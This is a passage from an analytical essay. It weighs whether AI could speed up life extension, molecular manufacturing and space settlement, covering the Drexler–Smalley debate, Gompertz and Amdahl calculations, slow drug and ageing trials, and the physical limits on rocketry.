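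De Grey planned to repair seven kinds of damage that build up in the body. His first milestone was to extend the remaining life of two-year-old mice from about one year to three. He thought that researchers with enough money could do this in about ten years, but nobody has done it yet. Twenty-eight scientists replied in 2005 that none of his proposed treatments had lengthened the life of any organism. That objection became weaker in 2016, when a team at the Mayo Clinic cleared senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and damage their surroundings, from mice, and the mice lived about a quarter longer. Clearing such cells was part of de Grey's plan, although the team used genetically engineered mice, not a treatment that doctors could give to people.

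Pessimists have also made bad forecasts. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years, although women in New Zealand had already passed that figure. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years per decade for 160 years, repeatedly exceeding its supposed limits.

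S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago, has a better record. In 1990 he and two colleagues argued that average life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85 without a breakthrough against ageing itself. Only a few places, such as Hong Kong, have since reached about that level for men and women together. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, as well as Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100 unless researchers could markedly slow ageing.

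The slowdown makes sense mathematically. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years of age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825:

risk at age x = a × e^(bx)

Here a sets the overall level of the risk of death and b, about 0.087 a year, sets how fast it rises with age. If medicine halved the risk at every age, people would face the risks of someone eight years younger, so they would live only about eight years longer. Raising life expectancy from 85 to 150 this way would require cutting the risk at every age by more than 99 percent. Slowing the rise is far more effective. If, from the age of 30, the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, a typical person would live to about 124.

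Olshansky's study is therefore good evidence that ordinary medical progress will not produce very long lives. It provides little evidence about treatments that slow or reverse ageing, because nobody in the data had received one. Olshansky favours research into such treatments.

Cellular reprogramming is the most ambitious approach now reaching human trials. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Switching the genes on only partly or briefly may restore some youthful features while the cell keeps its identity. In 2020 a Harvard team improved the sight of old mice and of mice with glaucoma-like eye damage by using three of the four genes, leaving out one that can cause cancer. In January 2026 US regulators cleared Life Biosciences to test a treatment based on those three genes in people with damaged optic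 nerves.

A trial like this mainly tests safety, in a small organ that doctors can easily observe. Even if it succeeds, treating the whole body would be much harder, because reprogramming that goes too far can cause tumours. The lifespan gains in animals are also smaller than they sound. In a 2024 experiment, very old mice that received the same three genes had a median remaining life of about 18 weeks, compared with 9 for untreated mice, an increase of 109 percent.

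The main obstacle to extending life is that researchers have no quick, trusted way to tell whether a treatment slows ageing in people. They have built "ageing clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, but nobody has shown that a treatment that turns back such a clock also makes people live longer. Until someone does, researchers have to wait for volunteers to fall ill or die. Drugs that delay some diseases of ageing could arrive within a decade or two, but there is no credible date for ending ageing altogether.

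### Molecular manufacturing: the Drexler–Smalley debate

In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked five researchers when someone would build a molecular assembler. Drexler said 2015, and the answers ranged from 2000 to 2025. All those years have passed, and nobody has built one. The work may just be difficult, but the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued that Drexler's machine could never work.

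Smalley raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001 and considered both fundamental. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was that the machine's arms would take up too much room. Whether an atom forms a bond depends on the atoms around it, so the machine would have to control all of them at once, with a separate arm for each. Because the arms would themselves consist of atoms, they could not all fit into a space about a billionth of a metre across. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom might bond to the arm carrying it and fail to come off.

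Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. In Drexler's design, a single tool would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, and the solid object being built would hold its own atoms in place. Designers could choose a tool that held the molecule more weakly than the object did, so the molecule would come off at the right moment. He added that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without an arm for every atom.

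In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley accepted that an assembler did not need such fingers and turned to enzymes. He argued that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked how assemblers that worked like enzymes could produce steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his machines would not use enzymes and would work dry, like tiny factories with conveyors and positioning arms. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would not make them react as the designer wished. Many atoms have to move in a particular way during a reaction, and he thought only something like an enzyme could guide them. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway machines.

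Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But the ribosome supports Drexler's case less than he supposed. It builds soft proteins in water, which doesn't show that a dry machine could build diamond. To argue that one could, Drexler relied mostly on calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Smalley was right that nobody had demonstrated the necessary chemistry, but wrong to treat that as proof that nobody ever could.

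An experiment in 2003 had already cast doubt on part of Smalley's last claim. Researchers in Osaka pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope against a silicon surface and used mechanical force alone to pull out a single atom and later put another in the gap. Simple motion can therefore control at least some reactions. In 2008 another Japanese-led team wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature by exchanging silicon atoms on the tip with tin atoms on a surface. Placing 12 atoms took about an hour and a half. Drexler's imagined assembler, at a million atoms per second, would be about 450 million times faster.

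Other groups have built useful things this way. In 2012 physicists in Sydney made a transistor around a single phosphorus atom, placed in silicon with a scanning microscope, and researchers now use the same method to make experimental quantum processors. In 2016 a group in Delft stored about a kilobyte of data by moving individual chlorine atoms on copper, at around −196 °C. In each case, a machine large enough to see, rather than one of molecular size, made a few flat structures.

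Chemists have come closer to molecular manufacturing in liquids. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a small molecule that moves along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds many every second. Protein designers have also made parts that fit together like an axle and a rotor, although they turn only through random jostling. Designing such proteins resembles the first stage of Drexler's 1981 plan.

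The main obstacle is going from placing a few atoms to making products in bulk. Smalley calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to make some 30 grams of material. Manufacturing would therefore need enormous numbers of machines, and they would have to make the parts for more machines without too many errors. Nobody has demonstrated one full cycle of this process, so there is no trend to extrapolate and no good basis for forecasting a date.

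### What money could have changed

A crewed visit to Mars is the clearest case of something possible but unfunded. NASA received more than 4 percent of US federal spending in 1966, during the Moon race, and receives less than half a percent today. After President Bush proposed going back to the Moon and on to Mars in 1989, cost estimates reached about $500 billion over several decades, and Congress refused to fund the plan. Engineers still had serious problems to solve, but von Braun and Bush were wrong about politics at least as much as about technology. By contrast, no amount of money could build a settlement today that would survive without Earth, because nobody has shown that a small group can keep a closed system running for decades.

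Life extension faces both kinds of delay. The TAME trial would test whether metformin, the diabetes drug that Scott and colleagues valued in their model, delays several diseases of ageing in about 3,000 older people. Its designers discussed the plan with US regulators in 2015, but ten years later they still lacked the money to begin. Metformin is cheap and has no patent, so no company could expect to profit from a good result. More money would settle that question within several years, but it would not provide a safe way to reprogram every organ, which nobody yet knows how to do. De Grey made his forecasts conditional on funding, which is reasonable but makes them hard to refute.

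Researchers don't know whether molecular manufacturing is possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be, and recommended funding experiments to find out. Little money followed, so the absence of molecular assemblers is weaker evidence against them than the failure of a large, well-funded programme would have been.

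AI has no such shortage of money, given how much companies now spend on data centres. But funding is partly a result of progress. Governments cut their support for AI in the 1970s because the results were disappointing, and investors returned when the results improved. People who believe in a stalled technology can always blame a lack of money, but sometimes investors stopped funding it because early work gave them no reason to continue.

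### Choosing a reference class

One way to forecast a new technology is to compare it with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. This helps correct for people's tendency to imagine their projects going well, but the forecaster must first decide which cases are similar. Space settlement, the end of ageing and molecular manufacturing all arrived late or not at all, and many of the people who promised them also promised AI. Someone who uses them as the reference class for AI might conclude that it will disappoint too.

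A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on that choice. If s out of n past cases succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The radical forms of the other three technologies all failed to arrive by the dates their supporters gave. With those three as the reference class, Laplace's rule of succession gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving on time. Todd's review supplies a different reference class of five measures: scores on FrontierMath and on a programming test, the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time, the share of work tasks done with AI, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI beat most forecasts on all five, so the same rule gives it a 6 in 7 chance of beating the next one. The estimate changes from 20 percent to 86 percent because of the choice of which cases to count.

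Neither number is very reliable. The five measures overlap, since a model that is better at programming will also earn more money, and they cover only a few years. They are also much easier targets than superintelligence. The class of three includes only technologies that people still call futuristic, and counting only unfulfilled forecasts makes it look as if such forecasts always fail. More's 1998 list of coming changes also included worldwide data networks and fast electronic communications, which people stopped thinking of as futuristic once they arrived.

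The comparison also depends on when someone makes it. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, dismissed talk of space travel as "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the following year, and in 1969 the United States met President Kennedy's deadline for landing people on the Moon. By then AI had already missed Simon and Newell's deadline. Someone who used progress in space travel to predict progress in AI would have been too optimistic in 1969 and could easily be too pessimistic now.

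AI would fit better in a class of technologies with similar obstacles and a similar recent record. It improves through fast, cheap experiments on computers, while Mars missions have to wait for the planets to line up and trials of anti-ageing drugs have to wait for people to grow old. AI also has paying customers at every stage, as aircraft and computer chips did, so developers can earn money before they reach its radical form, whereas a Mars base would mostly be an expense until it could support itself.

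AI's recent progress removes much of the reason for grouping it with the stalled technologies. In 1990 it was fair to say that AI, like assemblers and space colonies, kept missing its forecast dates and had little to show for the money spent on it. AI has since progressed enough that Simon's forecast of machines that can do any human work now looks far too early rather than foolish. But past success in AI has also misled people about what would come next. Deep Blue played chess better than any human, yet a program that could hold a useful conversation took another quarter of a century. If judgement turns out to be as different from coding as conversation was from chess, AI could keep beating forecasts on tasks with checkable results and still take decades to do everything people can.

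## Whether AI would bring the other three quickly

If AI is the source of the other three technologies, as Bostrom argued, their dates depend on when people build sufficiently capable AI and how long that AI then takes to end ageing, settle space and build things atom by atom. Some optimists expect the AI to need about ten years. Their critics answer that faster thinking can't shorten some steps in research, such as growing cells, flying rockets and watching volunteers get old.

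### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, one of the researchers Karnofsky consulted in 2016, now runs the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of being built. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, though it has no body of its own.

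Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the use of CRISPR to edit genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR as part of their immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. The same few people often make several such discoveries, and many don't depend on one another. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talented researchers, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

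CRISPR suggests that some discoveries only need someone to have the idea. But such cases are easy to pick out in hindsight. Biologists in 1990 knew of many other oddities in bacteria and would have needed experiments to find out which were useful.

Amodei concedes to sceptics that intelligence "may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust". Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people allow, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He doubts that biology could advance 100 years in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since many lines of research could run at once.

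Amodei predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150. He considers this in line with the past, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. That trend is weak support, since much of the gain came from preventing childhood deaths and can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take different treatments.

Amodei's essay covers only part of Bostrom's claim. He makes no forecast for molecular manufacturing, and he avoids space exploration because he thinks its science-fiction associations put readers off. He expects mind uploading to take longer than ten years even with powerful AI.

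### A century of progress in every field

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI is more likely than not to bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They discuss space settlement and atomically precise manufacturing as well as medicine.

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, because companies keep adding chips and models keep getting cheaper to run. Once AI matched all human researchers combined, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate. Allowing for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow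 about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

This calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the decade would need ten times as much thought as their model implies. This is the weakest step in their argument, because where thought can't replace experiments, even the ten-million-fold increase would not make up for a shortage of them.

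MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress could be enormous even if medicine and particle physics stood still, because mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation would advance so fast. That may be true, but life extension depends on medicine. Their better replies are that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the most informative experiments, that it could reanalyse old data, and that robots could run many experiments in parallel. They also expect robots to build more robots and factories, so that industrial output might double every few years or even months.

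### Why the slowest step matters most

Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of design and six of trials. If AI makes the design 100 times faster and leaves the trials alone, the project takes

4/100 + 6 = 6.04 years

Patients get the drug only about 1.7 times as soon. Even if the design took no time at all, they would save only another two weeks. Now suppose that a machine takes eight years to design and two to build. With the same AI, it takes

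8/100 + 2 = 2.08 years

so people get it nearly five times as soon. The AI is equally good in both cases, and only the share of the time that goes on design has changed.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses it to explain Amodei's forecast. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 percent consists of insights that each depend on the last, then science can't go more than ten times faster, and a century of progress takes at least ten years. This matches Amodei's figure, but the 90 percent is an assumption. And if AI made the routine work ten times faster, which the paper calls plausible, a century of progress would take 19 years rather than ten.

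The formula is also too pessimistic because it assumes that AI would go through the same steps, only faster. Researchers usually repeat a cycle of thinking and testing until something works. Ten rounds, each with four months of thinking and eight months of experiments, take ten years. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the project would still take six years and eight months. If AI also chose experiments so well that five rounds were enough, it would take three years and four months. Much of Amodei's case depends on AI reducing the number of rounds in this way.

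Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among tasks that all have to be done. If a third of the budget goes to machines and they become infinitely productive, a third of the work disappears and research goes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5, so research goes 2.25 times as fast overall. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks in this way, because telescopes and centrifuges stay as they are, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

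The gains are far larger if AI takes over people's tasks too. Benjamin Jones finds that progress could be 4 times as fast if infinitely productive AI did a quarter of the research work that people now do, and 225 times as fast if it did 90 percent. So the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. These figures depend on how strongly each task holds back the others. Jones bases that on research into how people's contributions combine, which may not apply to AI.

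History supports the emphasis on taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American businesses since 1950 would not have happened if machines had done only the tasks they already did that year, even if the machines had improved just as much. For AI to bring the other three technologies quickly, it would therefore have to take over tasks in laboratories, factories and clinics as well as on computers.

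Life extension resembles the drug project, but its trials could take longer than six years. A new spacecraft is more like the machine that takes two years to build, but a space settlement has to keep working for years before anyone knows it can survive. Molecular manufacturing is hard to compare with either because nobody knows how much of the remaining work is design.

### What AI has sped up so far

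Mathematics has almost no slow step, since a computer can check a proof. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

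*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, and that the rest of science will follow only as researchers find faster ways to test ideas. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) makes the same contrast in industry between software, which an AI can write and test thousands of times, and drugs and computer chips, which need physical tests.

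Automated laboratories can do some of those tests faster. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected reports of how much time AI and robots had saved, and the reported savings varied very widely.

| Task | Usual time | With AI or robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering a protein | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 1 to 2 times |
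| Making 20 compounds that target nerves | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
| Heating powders to form a solid material | 2 to 6 hours | 10 minutes | 12 to 36 times |
| 688 chemistry experiments | About 344 days | 8 days | About 40 times |
| A biomedical study done entirely on computers | 7 to 14 weeks | 8 hours | 150 to 300 times |

Some of these comparisons overstate the machines' advantage. The chemistry system handled 16 samples in parallel, while the estimate for people is based on doing one experiment at a time, at half a day each. The protein project, by contrast, lost time to shipping delays. Its researchers thought that better planning could cut the project's duration to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two.

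Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that the AI of 2025 could roughly double the speed of biomedical research. They also model a future AI that makes thinking 100 times faster and, with robots, laboratory work 25 times faster. Their hypothetical project would otherwise take 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including an unavoidable three-month wait for cells or animals. Faster thinking alone reduces the total from 36 months to about 12. Speeding up the laboratory work as well reduces it to 3.6 months, including the three-month wait.

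Eight senior biomedical researchers were asked whether such gains were realistic. Seven thought the estimate for running experiments was too high, and seven thought the same about the estimate for coming up with hypotheses. The sample is small, and the researchers may have been judging by the AI they knew. But they knew what had delayed their own projects, which had lasted six years on average. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

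Some of the delay comes from laboratories' working habits, which people could change without AI. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a company that set out to accelerate drug discovery with AI. Blekhman attributes the company's speed-up to having its own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and vets on standby, rather than to AI.

AI has been more useful for proteins and materials at the design stage. In a 2025 study, a team led by Stanford researchers had a group of AI agents plan a project to design nanobodies, small proteins similar to antibodies, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents settled on a method in a few days and produced 92 designs, two of which showed promising binding to recent variants in laboratory tests. AI shortened the planning, but people still had to make the proteins and find out which ones worked.

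In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The same month, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. At that rate, one laboratory would need more than 400 years to make everything GNoME had predicted, though 100 laboratories could do it in just over four. Outside chemists later disputed whether any of the 41 materials was new, and making materials faster is of limited use if the robot can't reliably identify what it has made.

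The effect of the slow step is clearest in drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule against it. The company said it chose the molecule, now called rentosertib, in early 2021, within 18 months of starting. That stage usually takes at least five or six years. Researchers then tested the drug for 12 weeks in 71 patients in China. Among the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase III trial, the last stage before a company normally applies for approval. Testing has already taken five and a half years, which is longer than the roughly four years AI saved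 in discovery.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, US regulators had not fully approved any AI-designed drug by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, on which they expect to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-designed could be disputed, because the company that discovered it used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

AI might save more time by reducing failures. In official US figures cited by the tracker, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase I, 33 percent of those pass Phase II, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass Phase III, so only 6 or 7 percent pass all three. A 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I, which is better than usual, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase II, where researchers first learn whether a drug seems to work. These samples are too small to show that AI chooses better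 drugs, but they are consistent with AI making molecules safer without yet adding much to the understanding of disease.

### How long it takes to observe slower ageing

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The mathematics supports him. To compare two groups reliably, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

patients in each, where d is the drug's effect divided by the ordinary variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei also points out that regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months. But those vaccines prevented an illness that many unvaccinated volunteers caught within weeks. Ageing takes decades.

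How long an ageing trial would take depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a trial gives the treatment to half of 3,000 people aged 70, and 2 percent of the untreated people die in the first year. If the treatment immediately halved the risk of death, as true rejuvenation might, researchers would have a good chance of seeing the difference in about a year and a half. If it only halved the rate at which that risk rises with age, the two groups' death rates would start out the same and diverge slowly, so the trial would need about nine years. Even with four times as many volunteers, it would need about six.

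Running more experiments in parallel would therefore help less than one might expect. Robots could process blood samples faster, but researchers would still have to wait for the volunteers to age. Simulation could in principle replace some of the waiting, but researchers would need a model of the whole body and would have to check its predictions against real people before relying on it for healthy people. Counting new cases of disease as well as deaths would bring results sooner.

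A reliable ageing clock would save the most time, which is why Amodei guesses that it might be the most important thing researchers need. AI could look for one now in blood samples given decades ago, since researchers already know how long many of the donors lived. Researchers could use those samples to test whether a clock predicts death, but not whether a new drug that turns back the clock also delays death, because none of the donors took the drug. Testing that would require at least one long trial.

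Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, has made an early claim of this kind. Its *《自然•生物技术》：英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* (2026) announces that six ageing clocks all showed a reversal of biological age in the patients from its 12-week trial. The agreement between the clocks is interesting, but these patients had a serious lung disease, so a drug that relieved it might make their blood look younger without slowing ageing in anyone else.

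AI could plausibly bring the first drugs that slow ageing within a decade of becoming as capable as Amodei describes, though it would take much longer to learn how far they extend life. Nobody alive today is within 30 years of turning 150, so nobody can confirm by example the doubling of lifespan he describes until after 2050. But a 60-year-old would not need that proof to take a treatment that had already reduced heart disease and cancer in a five-year trial.

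### Launch windows, mass and energy

Some limits on space travel come from physics. A rocket's mass at launch, divided by its mass when the fuel runs out, is

e^(Δv/v)

where Δv is the total change in speed it needs and v is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and exhaust from a methane engine leaves at about 3.6. The ratio is therefore about 13.6, so nearly 93 percent of a single-stage rocket has to be propellant. No designer can change that without a different fuel or kind of engine.

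Better design can still let rockets carry much more cargo. If the tanks and engines take up 5 percent of the launch mass, a little over 2 percent is left for cargo. Reducing the tanks and engines to 4 percent raises the cargo by more than 40 percent. Putting a kilogram into orbit takes at least 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs a dollar or two as electricity. Most of the price of a launch pays for building, testing and operating rockets, and AI and robots could reduce all of those costs.

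AI has begun to help design space hardware. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used AI-assisted software to design brackets and supports for telescopes, and reported in 2023 that some parts weighed up to two thirds less than conventional ones. They could design, analyse and prototype a part in as little as a week. In 2024 LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed from built-in engineering rules. The company went from the final specification to manufacturing in under two weeks. The engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, several hundred times less than each of the 39 engines on Starship and its booster. Designing one part quickly doesn't show that AI could design a complete vehicle, much less one that is safe for people.

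AI has also helped operate spacecraft. In December 2025 NASA used Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars, covering about 450 metres in total. The model used images taken from orbit to choose a series of points for the rover to follow. Engineers checked the plan on a simulated rover before sending it. Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so people can't steer machines there in real time. An AI on Mars could avoid much of this delay.

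AI could not make the launch windows for Mars more frequent. Only four or five occur each decade, so engineers would have few chances to learn from one mission before sending the next. But robots could build more ships for each window, which would let engineers try different designs at the same time. Engineers could also test most equipment on the Moon first. A more powerful engine would widen the windows, but engineers would have to build and test that too.

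The slowest steps in settling space involve people. Engineers could run 100 sealed habitats at once and find faults much sooner than with one, but showing that a habitat can work for ten years would still take ten years. Studying how a child grows up in Martian gravity would take about 18 years, and adding more scientists would not shorten that. Settlement by machines would avoid both delays, because robots need no food or air and do not have to grow up. AI could therefore bring permanent settlements of machines decades before self-supporting human towns.

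Looking much further ahead, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light. That is correct, but even with no losses, accelerating just one such probe would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about eight hours. The probe would also have to slow down at its destination and build an industry from one kilogram of machinery, which would probably require something like molecular manufacturing.

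### The first tools for placing atoms

Researchers in molecular manufacturing don't have to wait for clinical trials or launch windows. An experiment on a few atoms can take minutes, and a failure harms nobody. Simulation should also help more here than in research on ageing, because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms.

The difficulty is the amount of calculation. With a standard method, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure ten times as large takes about 1,000 times as long. AI models trained on the results of such calculations can give similar answers around 10,000 times faster. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a collection of more than 100 million of these calculations, which had taken about six billion hours of processor time. The molecules in the collection had at most about 350 atoms, though, while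 Drexler's imagined assembler had a billion.

AI can also operate the microscopes that move atoms. In 2022 researchers at Aalto University in Finland trained a program by trial and error to move silver atoms on a silver surface, and it built a pattern of 42 atoms by itself. This work is tedious and normally needs an expert's attention, so laboratories could run many microscopes at once if each had its own program. But moving atoms on a cold metal surface is much easier than bonding them into a solid object.

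AI can't skip straight to the machines in Drexler's designs, because building them would take molecular tools that people don't have yet. People could start with the microscopes or with designed proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the protein route as one possibility, since biologists are already learning to re-engineer the ribosome. Both routes need a series of working tools, each used to make a better one, and nobody knows how many stages that would take. If there were 20 stages and each took a year to get working, the first assembler would be 20 years away even with unlimited thought, compared with less than two years if each stage took a month.

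Progress could become much faster once a tool could make its own successor. Drexler's assembler would copy itself in 17 minutes, so an AI could test a new design within the hour, far sooner than it could get results from an ageing trial or a Mars mission. Some other delays would remain. Even if assemblers could build a Mars ship in a day, the crew would still have to wait for the planets to line up.

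All this assumes that the chemistry works. If Smalley was right, AI could not bring assemblers at all, but it might help show sooner that they are impossible. Researchers could simulate thousands of proposed reactions and try the most promising on a surface. After a few years, they could have much better evidence than the letters Drexler and Smalley exchanged in 2003 about whether a dry machine can build solid objects atom by atom.
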